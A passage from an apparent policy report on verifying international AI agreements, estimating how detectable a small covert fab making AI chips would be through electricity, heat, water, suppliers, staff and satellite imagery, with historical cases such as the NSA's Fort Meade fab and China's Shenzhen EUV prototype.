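Verifiers may also find packaging equipment harder to track than lithography equipment. Epoch AI says that US export controls leave out many of the tools for bonding, cutting and aligning dies. The United States restricts advanced bonding machines for the newer generation of HBM, but SemiAnalysis says that older machines can do the same job more slowly without adding much to the cost. The slower speed would matter little for a small line.

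### Designs without HBM

A violator who used ordinary memory instead of HBM would not need an HBM line. If the processor were a single die, the violator would not need an advanced packaging plant either, because the processor and memory chips could sit side by side on a circuit board, as in a graphics card. Phones, computers and games consoles use so much ordinary memory that a verifier could not realistically account for the amount a small programme needs.

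Ordinary memory delivers data more slowly. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR version of the Ascend 950 probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, which is common in phones. The chip reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. The slower rate matters most when an AI model generates text, because the processor has to read much of the model again for each new piece of a word. It matters less when the model processes a prompt or trains on large batches of data, because the processor can then do more calculations with the data it fetches.

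SemiAnalysis considers such memory unsuitable for leading language models and modern reinforcement learning, which generates a lot of text. That may be too pessimistic for a violator with slow processors. The 950PR has about half the H100's computing speed at 8-bit precision and about half its memory speed, so on paper two of them match one H100 in both. The main drawback is that the owner needs twice as many chips and has to connect them well.

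Other designs keep the data in SRAM on the processor itself, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The first processor from the American company Groq has 230 megabytes of SRAM on a die of about 725 mm², while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs 70 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, so it fits on one H100 but takes at least 305 of Groq's chips.

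Groq's chip would still suit a small fab in one respect, because it uses an old 14 nm process. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a line that starts 100 wafers a month could make about 42,000 chips a year, enough to run 137 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. Training is much less practical because it commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Even this modest model would need almost 5,000 chips, plus more to store the intermediate results of training.

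Cerebras, another American company, turns almost the whole wafer into one processor. Its second version, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, measures 46,225 mm² and has 850,000 tiny cores. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it would have about 230 flaws. A flawless wafer would be practically impossible by the Poisson formula, but Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes signals around the bad ones, so a flaw that ruins one core disables about a millionth of the processor.

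A fab with poor yield could benefit more from this design than from any other. If nearly every wafer worked, 100 wafers a month would give 1,200 processors a year. Even if each did the work of only five H100s, together they would match 6,000 H100s, whereas the same line would make only 1,300 flawless dies of the H100's size. The processor's 40 gigabytes of SRAM are too small to hold large models, but Cerebras can train them by storing their parameters in ordinary external memory and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time.

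To make this design, TSMC had to find a way to print wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut the dies apart. The finished system draws about 20 kilowatts, and its package has to power and cool the whole wafer without cracking it as it heats up. Some flaws, such as a short circuit in the power supply, can disable far more than one core. A violator would have to solve these problems with its own engineers and then write software for a machine that few people have programmed.

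## What a fab reveals at different sizes

A production line that makes a few thousand AI processors a year needs power, water, rare machines and experienced people, and each leaves evidence that outsiders might notice. Making fewer wafers reduces some of this evidence but hardly affects the rest.

Two early papers set out most of the methods for finding a secret fab. Baker proposed that states look for secret construction by national technical means (satellites and other monitoring that needs no permission from the state concerned), check fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases, and make challenge inspections of suspicious sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It suggests that remote sensing could find chip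 plants as well as data centres, but explains how this would work only for data centres. Neither paper estimates how small a fab would have to be to escape each method.

The table gives rough estimates for a large fab and two small lines that use immersion DUV. The 100-wafer line has the roughly 100 tools and 2,000 square metres of cleanroom estimated earlier. The 1,000-wafer line has 50% more tools because it needs second copies of the slower ones.

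| Trace | 50,000 wafers a month | 1,000 a month | 100 a month | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 75 MW | 4.5 MW | 3 MW | Utilities |
| Waste heat | 75 MW | 4.5 MW | 3 MW | Satellites, aircraft |
| Process water per day | 13,000 m³ | 260 m³ | 26 m³ | Utilities, inspectors |
| Boxes of 25 blank wafers per month | 2,000 | 40 | 4 | Wafer makers, customs |
| Cleanroom | 40,000 m² | 3,000 m² | 2,000 m² | Satellites, builders |
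| Tools | Well over 1,000 | 150 | 100 | Toolmakers, customs |
| Staff | 2,000 or more | 250 | 200 | Insiders, intelligence agencies |

### Electricity and heat

A large commercial fab uses very roughly 1,100 kilowatt-hours per 300 mm wafer on a 7 nm-class process. At 50,000 wafers a month, that comes to about 75 MW. Scaling down in proportion would give only 150 kW for a line that starts 100 wafers a month.

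The true figure would be much higher, because vacuum pumps, heaters and fans keep running when a tool has no wafer in it. If the average tool draws 20 kW and each square metre of cleanroom needs 0.5 kW for air handling and cooling, a hundred tools in 2,000 square metres draw about 3 MW. The smallest line has 1/500 of the large fab's output but still uses 1/25 of its electricity.

An EUV scanner draws a little over 1 MW when it is exposing wafers, roughly ten times as much as an immersion scanner. A pilot line with one EUV scanner would need about 4 MW at its peak. On such a small line the scanner would be idle most of the time, so it might add much less to the monthly electricity bill than if it ran constantly.

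A utility would see the smallest fab as a 3 MW load that hardly changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centres, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many factories also have flat loads. They think even a steady 10 MW load does not show what is inside a building. Scher and Thiergart compare a 6 MW data centre, which uses twice as much power as the smallest fab, to about 5,500 American homes, and they think power use is not a good way to find a data centre that small.

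Grid data may also be hard to get. If a state is running the fab, the state's utilities are unlikely to report it, and a foreign government might have to obtain the data by espionage, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. A fab with its own generators might not appear in the data.

Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the building must remove. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5–10 MW. Smaller sites use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. Both small lines in the table fall below the threshold, so their cooling equipment would look ordinary from above.

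SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and claims that they show when a data centre starts running. A roof over 2,000 square metres would fill about 160 pixels in such an image, enough to show that it is warm. Baker mentions a simpler sign, the lack of snow build-up on a heated building's roof. An analyst couldn't tell from either sign whether the heat comes from a fab, a bakery or a server room.

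### Water, chemicals and deliveries

As a fab gets smaller, its water use falls more than its electricity use. A fab needs about 8 cubic metres of water per wafer, mostly for rinsing, so a large one uses as much as a small city. A line that starts 100 wafers a month needs about 26 cubic metres a day, less than many hotels. If the building uses evaporative cooling, removing 3 MW of heat takes another 105 cubic metres a day, so most of the water goes to cooling.

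An inspector might learn more from sampling the sewer than from reading the water meter. Fabs use hydrofluoric acid to etch silicon oxide and a chemical called TMAH to develop photoresist, and their wastewater can contain fluoride, TMAH and copper. A drug factory would have little reason to discharge that mixture, but an older fab or a display factory could produce similar wastewater.

Sampling the air from a distance is much less promising. Etching and chamber cleaning release fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride, which stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. With good exhaust treatment, a fab might release the equivalent of 20 grams per wafer, or 24 kilograms a year at 100 wafers a month. Aluminium smelters release the same gas by the tonne. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that detects nuclear tests from sound waves and airborne particles. A small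 fab emits nothing distinctive enough for a similar network to detect.

Nitrogen use, unlike that of the other bulk supplies, depends more on the number of tools than on the number of wafers. Fabs use nitrogen to flush pumps, pipes and wafer containers, even when production stops. If each of a hundred tools needed 5 cubic metres an hour, the line would use about 15 tonnes a day, or most of a road tanker's load. Large fabs often have an air-separation plant next door, whose tall columns are easy to spot in satellite images. A small line would probably have storage tanks or a compact generator, as many hospitals and food factories do.

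Someone watching the gate would learn very little from the other deliveries, because they are small. The 100-wafer line needs four boxes of blank wafers a month. If each of 80 lithography steps uses 3 millilitres of photoresist on each wafer, the line needs about 24 litres a month, which would fit in a car. The companies that sell the wafers and resist might learn a lot, however.

### Tools, parts and materials

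A small fab is easier to detect through its suppliers than by satellite. Even the smallest line needs nearly all the types of tools and materials that a large fab does, including very pure gases, polishing slurries, resists for 193 nm light and blank photomasks. The quantities are tiny, but only a few companies make several of these products. Photoresist also spoils, usually within a year, so one large purchase before an agreement would not supply a line for long.

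Harack and colleagues suggest tracking specialised equipment and materials, such as EUV machines, to identify every relevant fab. Scher and Thiergart would extend the tracking to inputs ranging from raw materials to cleanroom components. They estimate that setting this up would take one to three years, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, but they have low confidence in most such estimates. They also doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

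That doubt is reasonable for wafers and common gases, which thousands of legitimate customers buy. It applies less to photoresist for immersion lithography, since a buyer without a known immersion scanner would have little reason to want it. Verifiers could compare each customer's purchases with its declared tools and ask about any purchases that don't match.

Customs records would probably miss a small fab. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a sudden surge in imports of AI hardware, far beyond what declared facilities in the region require. Looking for a similar surge in chip equipment would work for a large fab, which imports more than a thousand machines. But a small fab that imports a hundred tools over two years receives only about one a week. If those tools cost $500 million in total and the country imports $30 billion of chip equipment a year, they would make up less than 1%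 of its chip equipment imports.

Tracking individual machines works better because it does not depend on the fab's size. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A similar programme could track each scanner by serial number and confirm every few months that it was still where its owner said it was. It would have to cover second-hand sales, and it would miss machines a state makes for itself.

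Servicing the machines leaves a trail for years after the purchase. Most breakdowns need only an adjustment, but some need a lens, a pump or a circuit board that only the toolmaker sells. Light use would reduce wear, though seals and electronics also age in idle machines. An order for parts from a customer with no matching machine would give the toolmaker strong evidence that something was wrong.

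Spending also falls less than output as a fab gets smaller. The smallest line would cost at least $600 million, compared with more than $10 billion for a large advanced fab. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusual purchases, as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. This might catch payments to foreign suppliers, but outsiders would have much less to find if a government paid domestic companies through its own banks.

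If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* says the AI chip supply chain is relatively easy to monitor and hard to replicate in secret because so few companies dominate it. This is a good argument for a state that has to start from nothing, but a weaker one for a state that already makes its own etchers, resists and wafers, because it controls the companies that hold the relevant sales records.

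### Construction

Satellites can follow the construction of a large fab for years. The site has cranes, deep foundations, a new electrical substation and a building hundreds of metres long. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images as a highly feasible way to detect new fabs, along with data centres and power plants, and say states could use this method within a year.

A cleanroom of 2,000 square metres would fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Even with offices, pumps and water treatment, the whole site might need only 5,000 square metres of floor space. If the owner converted an existing building, the only visible changes might be new chillers, exhaust stacks and tanks. An analyst could date these changes from old images, but only if they were looking at the right building.

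Builders would know more, because companies that specialise in cleanrooms would recognise a chip line from the plans. A lithography scanner needs a floor that hardly vibrates, and the air system has to hold temperature and humidity within very narrow limits. These companies also build cleanrooms for drug and display makers, so a verifier would need the specifications as well as a list of customers.

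### People who know

A fab needs a minimum number of staff for the same reason it needs a minimum number of tools. Suppose every four types of tool need one process engineer and one equipment engineer. A line with 105 types then needs about 50 engineers. Four shifts of 25 technicians add 100 people, and yield analysis, building maintenance and management might add another 50. The total of about 200 would hardly change if output rose from 10 wafers a month to several hundred.

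*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on such people. Three of its six layers of verification for large-scale AI work are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It treats satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections for hidden computers as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. The report concerns data centres and AI developers, but the number of people involved is similar. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not many more than the staff of a minimal fab.

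A simple model shows how the number of insiders matters. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p* is one in 1,000, 200 people would have about a 45% chance of exposing the fab within three years, and 2,000 people would have a chance above 99%. If *p* is one in 5,000, those chances fall to 11% and 70%.

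The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. Baker and colleagues accept that a violator might use a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group. Harack and colleagues go further, arguing that interviews and whistleblowing are severely limited when the stakes are high, because the state can choose loyal people and control who meets the inspectors. But people outside the staff, such as suppliers, builders, relatives and former colleagues, may each know part of what is happening, and foreign intelligence agencies can look for this information without the state's consent. According to Baker, such agencies have supplied most of the leads to undeclared nuclear sites.

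Counting experts is less useful for finding a small fab. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI, chip design or chip production. Harack and colleagues add that the more money and people a country uses in declared chip production, the less it has left for a secret programme. This puts a rough limit on a large covert programme. But 200 people are 1% of the staff of a chipmaker with 20,000 employees, which is less than many companies lose to ordinary turnover in a year. Verifiers would need to know which engineers had left and what they could do.

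### What tests on data centres have found

The closest measured evidence on satellite detection is for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find those above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

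Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. Even if the classifier could find half of all small data centres, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody has tried to hide the data centre. If someone actively hid it, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go unnoticed.

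Other work suggests that satellites are better at checking a known site than at finding an unknown one. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two well-known data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, and finds that the images contradict some of their owners' announcements. Epoch AI searches more widely, using news, permits and company documents as well as images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI told readers it would miss some obscure data centres, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Even the large fab in the table is below 100 MW.

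The 10 MW threshold probably doesn't carry over directly to fabs. A data centre of that size stands out because it has so much cooling for a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten give a footprint of about 2,000 square metres, which works out to 5 kW of heat per square metre. A 3 MW fab in a building of 5,000 square metres would release only 0.6 kW per square metre, so its cooling would stand out much less.

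A fab has features that a data centre lacks, such as exhaust scrubbers, nitrogen tanks, separate stores for toxic gases and a plant for treating acid waste. An analyst who knew to look for this combination might recognise a fab that draws well under 10 MW. A classifier trained on data centres would not have learned it, and there are few small advanced fabs to train a new one on. The pilot lines in Leuven, Albany and Chitose would make a useful first test. If analysts who did not know the addresses could not tell these lines from nearby industrial buildings, they would be unlikely to find a smaller line whose owner was trying to hide it.

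Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that covert fabs would remain larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that matter at the same threshold, but they offer no measurements. Whether a fab would draw more power than the data centre depends on how many chips the violator wants. By their figures, 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW, less than the smallest fab. But the line with 100 wafer starts a month could make about 6,900 H100-equivalents in a year if it matched SMIC's estimated yield, and those chips would draw at least 7 MW, more than twice as much as the fab that made them. Their claim is more convincing when applied to suppliers and staff, because a data centre needs far fewer specialised machines and people.

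### Buildings that look like a small fab

A method that recognises small fabs will also flag buildings that resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, of which only 335 to 1,325 exceed 10 MW. A search for steady loads of a few megawatts would turn up many data centres, even before counting other kinds of building.

Figures for cleanrooms are harder to find, so these are only orders of magnitude. The world probably has more than a thousand chip fabs, including old and small ones. Universities and government laboratories run several hundred research cleanrooms, and drug companies have thousands of plants with sterile areas. Makers of displays, LEDs, medical devices and satellites also have cleanrooms.

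A drug plant may look like a covert fab from above because it has filtered air, purified water and large chillers, but it doesn't buy etchers or arsine, a toxic gas that fabs use as a source of dopant. A university laboratory often has one tool of each kind, like the smallest working line, but most of its tools handle smaller wafers, and few laboratories have an immersion scanner. An old fab that makes power chips or sensors is the hardest to tell apart from a covert fab because it has similar gases, exhaust and wastewater, and employs people with many of the same skills.

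The number of look-alikes matters as much as the accuracy of the method. Suppose a country has 3,000 look-alike buildings and one covert fab. A method that catches 90% of covert fabs and wrongly flags 5% of look-alikes would produce about 150 false alarms. Each flagged building would have about a 0.6% chance of being the fab.

A second method with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to seven or eight, and a third would leave fewer than one on average. But if verifiers investigated only buildings that all three methods had flagged, their chance of missing the fab would rise from 10% to 27%. These figures assume that the methods fail independently. Power and heat are nearly the same measurement, so using both adds little. Combining an electricity record with a suspicious order for scanner parts would help much more.

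Inspectors could also visit buildings on weaker evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, according to Baker, so 150 visits would be modest by comparison. Getting permission would be harder than finding inspectors. Under its older agreements, the agency can ask for a special inspection of a suspicious site, but in practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first, and it rarely asks. Harack and colleagues add that a state might abuse challenge inspections to see places unrelated to the agreement, and that an intelligence agency that knows about a hidden site may keep quiet to protect its source.

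Once inside, an inspector could tell a drug plant from a fab within minutes. To recognise an advanced line in a fab presented as an old one, the inspector would have to check the wafer size and the model of each scanner. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also use the floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate a fab's maximum output. For a small line, the number of scanners gives a very loose upper limit, because even one scanner has far more capacity than the line needs. The number of etchers and deposition tools would give a tighter limit. But if the agreement required states to declare every advanced fab, a working line in an undeclared building would be a violation whatever its output.

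## Secret and shielded chip programmes on record

Nobody has publicly documented a secret fab for AI chips, so there is no direct test of these estimates. But governments and companies have kept other fabs, chips and chipmaking machines at least partly secret, and some of those programmes later became public.

### The NSA's fab at Fort Meade

The nearest precedent for a small state fab is the one the US National Security Agency (NSA) had at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to make chips for encryption. Argonne National Laboratory, which assessed the fab's support systems, reports that the NSA received authorisation for it in 1983 and that construction began in January 1986. The chipmaker National Semiconductor ran the fab from 1990.

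*NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, a trade article by Rhea from the late 1990s, reports that the facility cost more than $200 million. It had 20,000 square feet (about 1,900 square metres) of cleanroom and another 4,800 square feet (450 square metres) for packaging. That is close to the 2,000 square metres estimated earlier for a hundred tools. However, the chips had features of 500 nm or more and only two or three layers of wiring, so they needed far fewer steps than an AI processor, which weakens the match as evidence for the estimate.

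The fab started about 1,000 six-inch wafers a month, equal in total area to 250 standard wafers. Rhea reports yields of around 15% for large dies and 80–90% for small ones, which the NSA described as comparable to the industry average. It probably helped that an experienced company was running a process already several years old. Output had grown from about 3,000 dies at the start to 450,000 a year, spread over some 150 designs, but a violator that wanted only one design could use the whole line for it.

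It is unclear how long the fab stayed secret. *NSA Wafer Fab* (1994), a post on an internet mailing list, calls its existence common knowledge since 1989–90. If this weak source is right, outsiders knew about the fab by the time it opened, about four years after construction began. The NSA exhibited at technical conferences from 1993 and later looked for customers elsewhere in the government.

The NSA was more secretive about what its Fort Meade fab made than about the building, which became known. An archived NSA web page describes the fab's circuits as usually highly classified. A press article that Olsen (1997) forwarded to a mailing list also mentions an NSA chip research laboratory at an undisclosed location in Maryland. For a verifier looking for undeclared fabs, though, the building matters more than what is made in it.

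The NSA eventually closed the fab because of cost. GAO's *Defense Microelectronics* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the NSA's estimate that upgrading the plant for the next generation of circuits would cost $1.7 billion. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) says the NSA could not afford this. The agency planned to close the fab and buy from IBM instead, through a joint programme for which the Pentagon budgeted $22–45 million a year.

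The NSA's estimate is a warning about the earlier figure of roughly $600 million for a minimal 7 nm line without EUV. It is nearly three times as high, for circuits that would have been much simpler. It included work on the building, and the NSA may have wanted spare tools and more capacity than a minimal line needs. Even so, the real cost of a minimal line could be well above $600 million. (Old technology is far cheaper. GAO puts the equipment at a small Pentagon fab in Sacramento, which replaces discontinued chips with the help of used tools, at only $12 million.)

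The arrangement with IBM did not last either. IBM sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which decided in 2018 not to develop processes finer than 12 nm (Blessing 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Pentagon thus lost its secure source of the most advanced chips. In 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion for the Secure Enclave programme.

Mui (2024), in *What's really inside a secret chips project*, reports that Secure Enclave would probably set aside part of a commercial plant for defence and intelligence work. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called it "a little thing on top of a big commercial thing". The project and its price are public, but the agencies in charge would not discuss its design.

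The United States tried a small separate fab for secret chips, then gave it up and turned to large commercial plants. A violator might make the same choice, which would make undeclared production inside a declared fab a bigger risk than a separate covert fab. However, the NSA needed newer technology every few years, while a state that wanted one kind of chip for three years could let its fab become obsolete.

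### What chips revealed about their makers

In July 2022, the research firm TechInsights reported that it had taken apart a Bitcoin-mining machine and found a chip that SMIC had made on a 7 nm-class process. SMIC had discussed developing a process in this range but had not announced this chip. The machine had been on sale since about July 2021, so SMIC had been making such chips for at least a year before the public learned of them.

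A mining chip is a sensible first product for a difficult process because it is small and consists mostly of one simple circuit repeated many times. One defect per square centimetre would ruin almost every die the size of the H100's but leave about 82% of 20 mm² dies flawless. The discovery therefore showed that SMIC had a working process but gave little evidence of whether it could make large AI processors. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC began shipping chips from its improved 7 nm process in 2023. SMIC used that process to make the main processor for a Huawei phone as well as AI chips.

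TechInsights could examine the chip because anyone could buy the machine that contained it, but the owner of a covert fab would have no reason to sell its chips. Taking chips apart would be more useful if inspectors found unregistered processors in a data centre and wanted to know who had made them.

In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, even though US rules had barred the company from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei.

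A line that started 100 wafers a month would need more than a century to match that number at the 30% yield assumed earlier. Deceiving a known fab about its customer produced far more chips than a small secret fab could have made. An agreement that monitored fabs but not their customers would leave this route open.

### The fabs around Huawei

After US sanctions cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, it began to assemble its own supply chain. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used ownership links, satellite images and estimates of equipment purchases to trace a network of companies that make chips, memory, materials and equipment. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

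Bloomberg had reported on the network in 2023, so it stayed out of public view for perhaps a year or two. The buildings were visible, but Huawei's control over the companies that owned them was hidden, which allowed some of those companies to buy tools that Huawei could not. In 2024 Huawei still depended mainly on SMIC for domestically made AI chips, so the network was buying tools well before it became an important source of chips.

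Satellite images helped show which fabs were neighbours. Patel and colleagues point to a company not on the US sanctions list that was building a cleanroom across the street from a sanctioned maker of advanced chips. At SMIC, an overhead track carries wafers between a sanctioned building and an unsanctioned one. Patel and colleagues suspect that the neighbours share tools. The images make this plausible but cannot show which machine processed a wafer.

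Purchase records don't establish where a machine ends up, because a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and move the tool later. American officials have trouble checking in person because visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also cites a Reuters report that the chipmaker Huali is preparing a 7 nm line at its Shanghai fab, with equipment from suppliers that Reuters could not identify. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what the fab contains, even though its location is publicly known.

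These signs would be of little use for finding a small fab. Analysts noticed the network partly because it was one of the largest buyers in the industry. The $500 million set of tools assumed earlier for a minimal line would be about 7% of what the network spent in one year. If someone moved a hundred of its machines to an undeclared building, the totals would not change, so only checks on individual machines would reveal the move.

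### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

The best-documented case of strict secrecy is a single prototype EUV scanner that Chinese scientists built in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters revealed it in December 2025. Potkin reports in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* that the scientists completed it in early 2025 and that it was generating EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

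ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team failed to build one that small and made its prototype many times larger to get more power. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The estimate of 20 square metres per tool would be much too low for such a machine. In a covert fab, a home-made EUV scanner might take up as much floor as all the other tools together.

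Former ASML engineers were essential to the project. Some recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names with colleagues, including people they already knew from ASML. About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt components of lithography machines while cameras filmed their desks. Huawei coordinated a wider effort involving thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. It kept its teams apart so that few people knew the whole plan. Some employees slept on site during the working week.

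Even this programme left public traces. A research institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists on its website. A team led by a former ASML expert on light sources filed eight patents in 18 months. Some parts came from old ASML machines on the second-hand market, where intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer's identity. An outsider could have concluded from this that China was working hard on EUV, which was already known, but not that it had a machine running. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already producing light, ASML's chief executive said that China would need many years to develop the technology.

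People who knew about the project described it to Reuters. The government initiative behind it was six years old by then, though the finished prototype had stayed out of the news for less than a year. This allows a very rough estimate of how often insiders talk. If 2,000 people worked on the project for six years and two of them went to the press, the rate is one leak per 6,000 person-years. If only 200 of them knew enough to give the secret away, it is one per 600.

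Under the simple insider model used earlier, these rates would give a fab with 200 staff a 10% to 63% chance of exposure within three years. The method probably overstates the risk, because it uses a project that is known only because people talked. But it leaves out anything that insiders told foreign intelligence agencies in private.

### Chinese lithography tools in late 2026

A covert fab does not need EUV, so China's progress with immersion DUV may matter more. Chinese fabs have been using second-hand parts to improve their older ASML immersion scanners. The upgrades include new lenses, sensors and stages (the platforms that hold the wafer), according to *Financial Times* reporting reproduced in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that engineers from other companies did the work on site. Since a fab doesn't always need ASML's help to maintain or even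 improve a scanner, a lack of service requests to ASML is weak evidence that a machine is idle.

Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had also begun producing its own immersion scanners, with limited commercial use to follow. This weakens any plan to count scanners from foreign suppliers' records. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese manufacturer's records, and probably its factory, from the first machine onwards, since a minimal line requires only one scanner.

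*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography expert at Hanyang University in South Korea, who recalls that China announced a scanner with the same 193 nm light as these machines a few years ago. He has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. A scanner can print well in a demonstration and still align layers too poorly for multi-patterning at 7 nm.

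The latest public advance in EUV is a light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that in October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype that produces a little over 15 watts and has 90% domestic components. That is about 3% of the power of the sources in ASML's current scanners, which produce roughly 500–600 watts. The company expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its source.

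By the earlier calculation, that would still be enough to expose roughly 150 wafers a month if the rest of the scanner were as good as ASML's. But the rest is harder to build. Potkin reports that the Shenzhen prototype lags behind mainly because the team has struggled to obtain optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Verifiers should therefore pay at least as much attention to who can make EUV mirrors as to announcements about the power of light sources.

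The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years, but they were judging by commercial standards, which a covert fab would not have to meet. They also suspect that China publicises prototypes partly to attract funding and to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. Public claims may therefore overstate how good Chinese tools are, but the Shenzhen project shows that important work can also go on unannounced.

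### How far these cases can be trusted

The cases differ so much that their dates are only loosely comparable. The table shows the time until the public found out, and intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

| Programme | Size | Time out of public view | What revealed it | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA fab | 1,900 m² of cleanroom | Perhaps 4 years from the start of construction | Unclear; the NSA later advertised it | 450,000 dies a year |
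| SMIC's 7 nm process | Part of a large, known chipmaker | About 1 year from first sales | A chip taken from a product | Mining chips, then phone and AI processors |
| Huawei-linked fabs | $7.3 billion of foreign tools in 2024 | Perhaps 1–2 years | Ownership links, purchases, satellite images | Little by 2024 |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Most of a factory floor | Up to 6 years, less than 1 of them after completion | Insiders | EUV light but no chips by December 2025 |

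None of these programmes had to hide from treaty inspectors. Inspectors with a right to visit suspicious sites might have found some of them sooner, but a state that expected inspections would also have tried harder to keep its secret. The NSA exhibited at conferences, SMIC sold its chips to the public, and Huawei's partners built their fabs beside busy streets. How quickly outsiders discovered these programmes is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would discover one whose owner had much more to lose from exposure.

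The table cannot include programmes that have stayed secret. The public record would look the same if three other states had run small fabs for ten years without anyone noticing. The record can show that secrecy sometimes fails, and roughly how, but it cannot be used to estimate how often secrecy succeeds.

The record also has the fewest examples near the size that matters most, that of the smallest working line. SMIC and the Huawei network are far larger, and the Shenzhen project is a single machine backed by a national research effort. Only the fab at Fort Meade came close to that size in floor area, and its owner stopped trying to hide it within a few years.

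## Whether any size is both hidden and useful

We can't tell from the historical record whether a covert fab would succeed, because so few known secret programmes were close to the size of a minimal line. We can learn more from a rough calculation, which starts with how many chips a violator would need.

### How many chips would matter

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals for an agreement: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts these limits into H100s, using the speeds assumed earlier. A dash means the proposal sets no such limit.

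| Proposal | Largest cluster without a licence or monitoring | Largest cluster allowed at all | Largest training run allowed, as H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | — | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | — | — | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 1,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

A line that starts 100 wafers a month and matches SMIC's estimated yield would make about 6,900 H100-equivalents a year, or 19 a day. Its output would pass the limit of 16 within a day and Aguirre's licensing limit within eight weeks. It would take about 17 months to make 10,000 and more than 14 years to make 100,000.

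The lowest limit, 16 H100s, is meant to bring nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, so it is a poor guide to how many chips a violator would want. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and no government would build a $600 million fab to own a few more than that. Stocks of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents are more useful benchmarks.

The leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025, and their performance was doubling every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. At that rate, a leading system in December 2026 would be more than four times as powerful as one from early 2025. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would therefore be almost two years behind the frontier.

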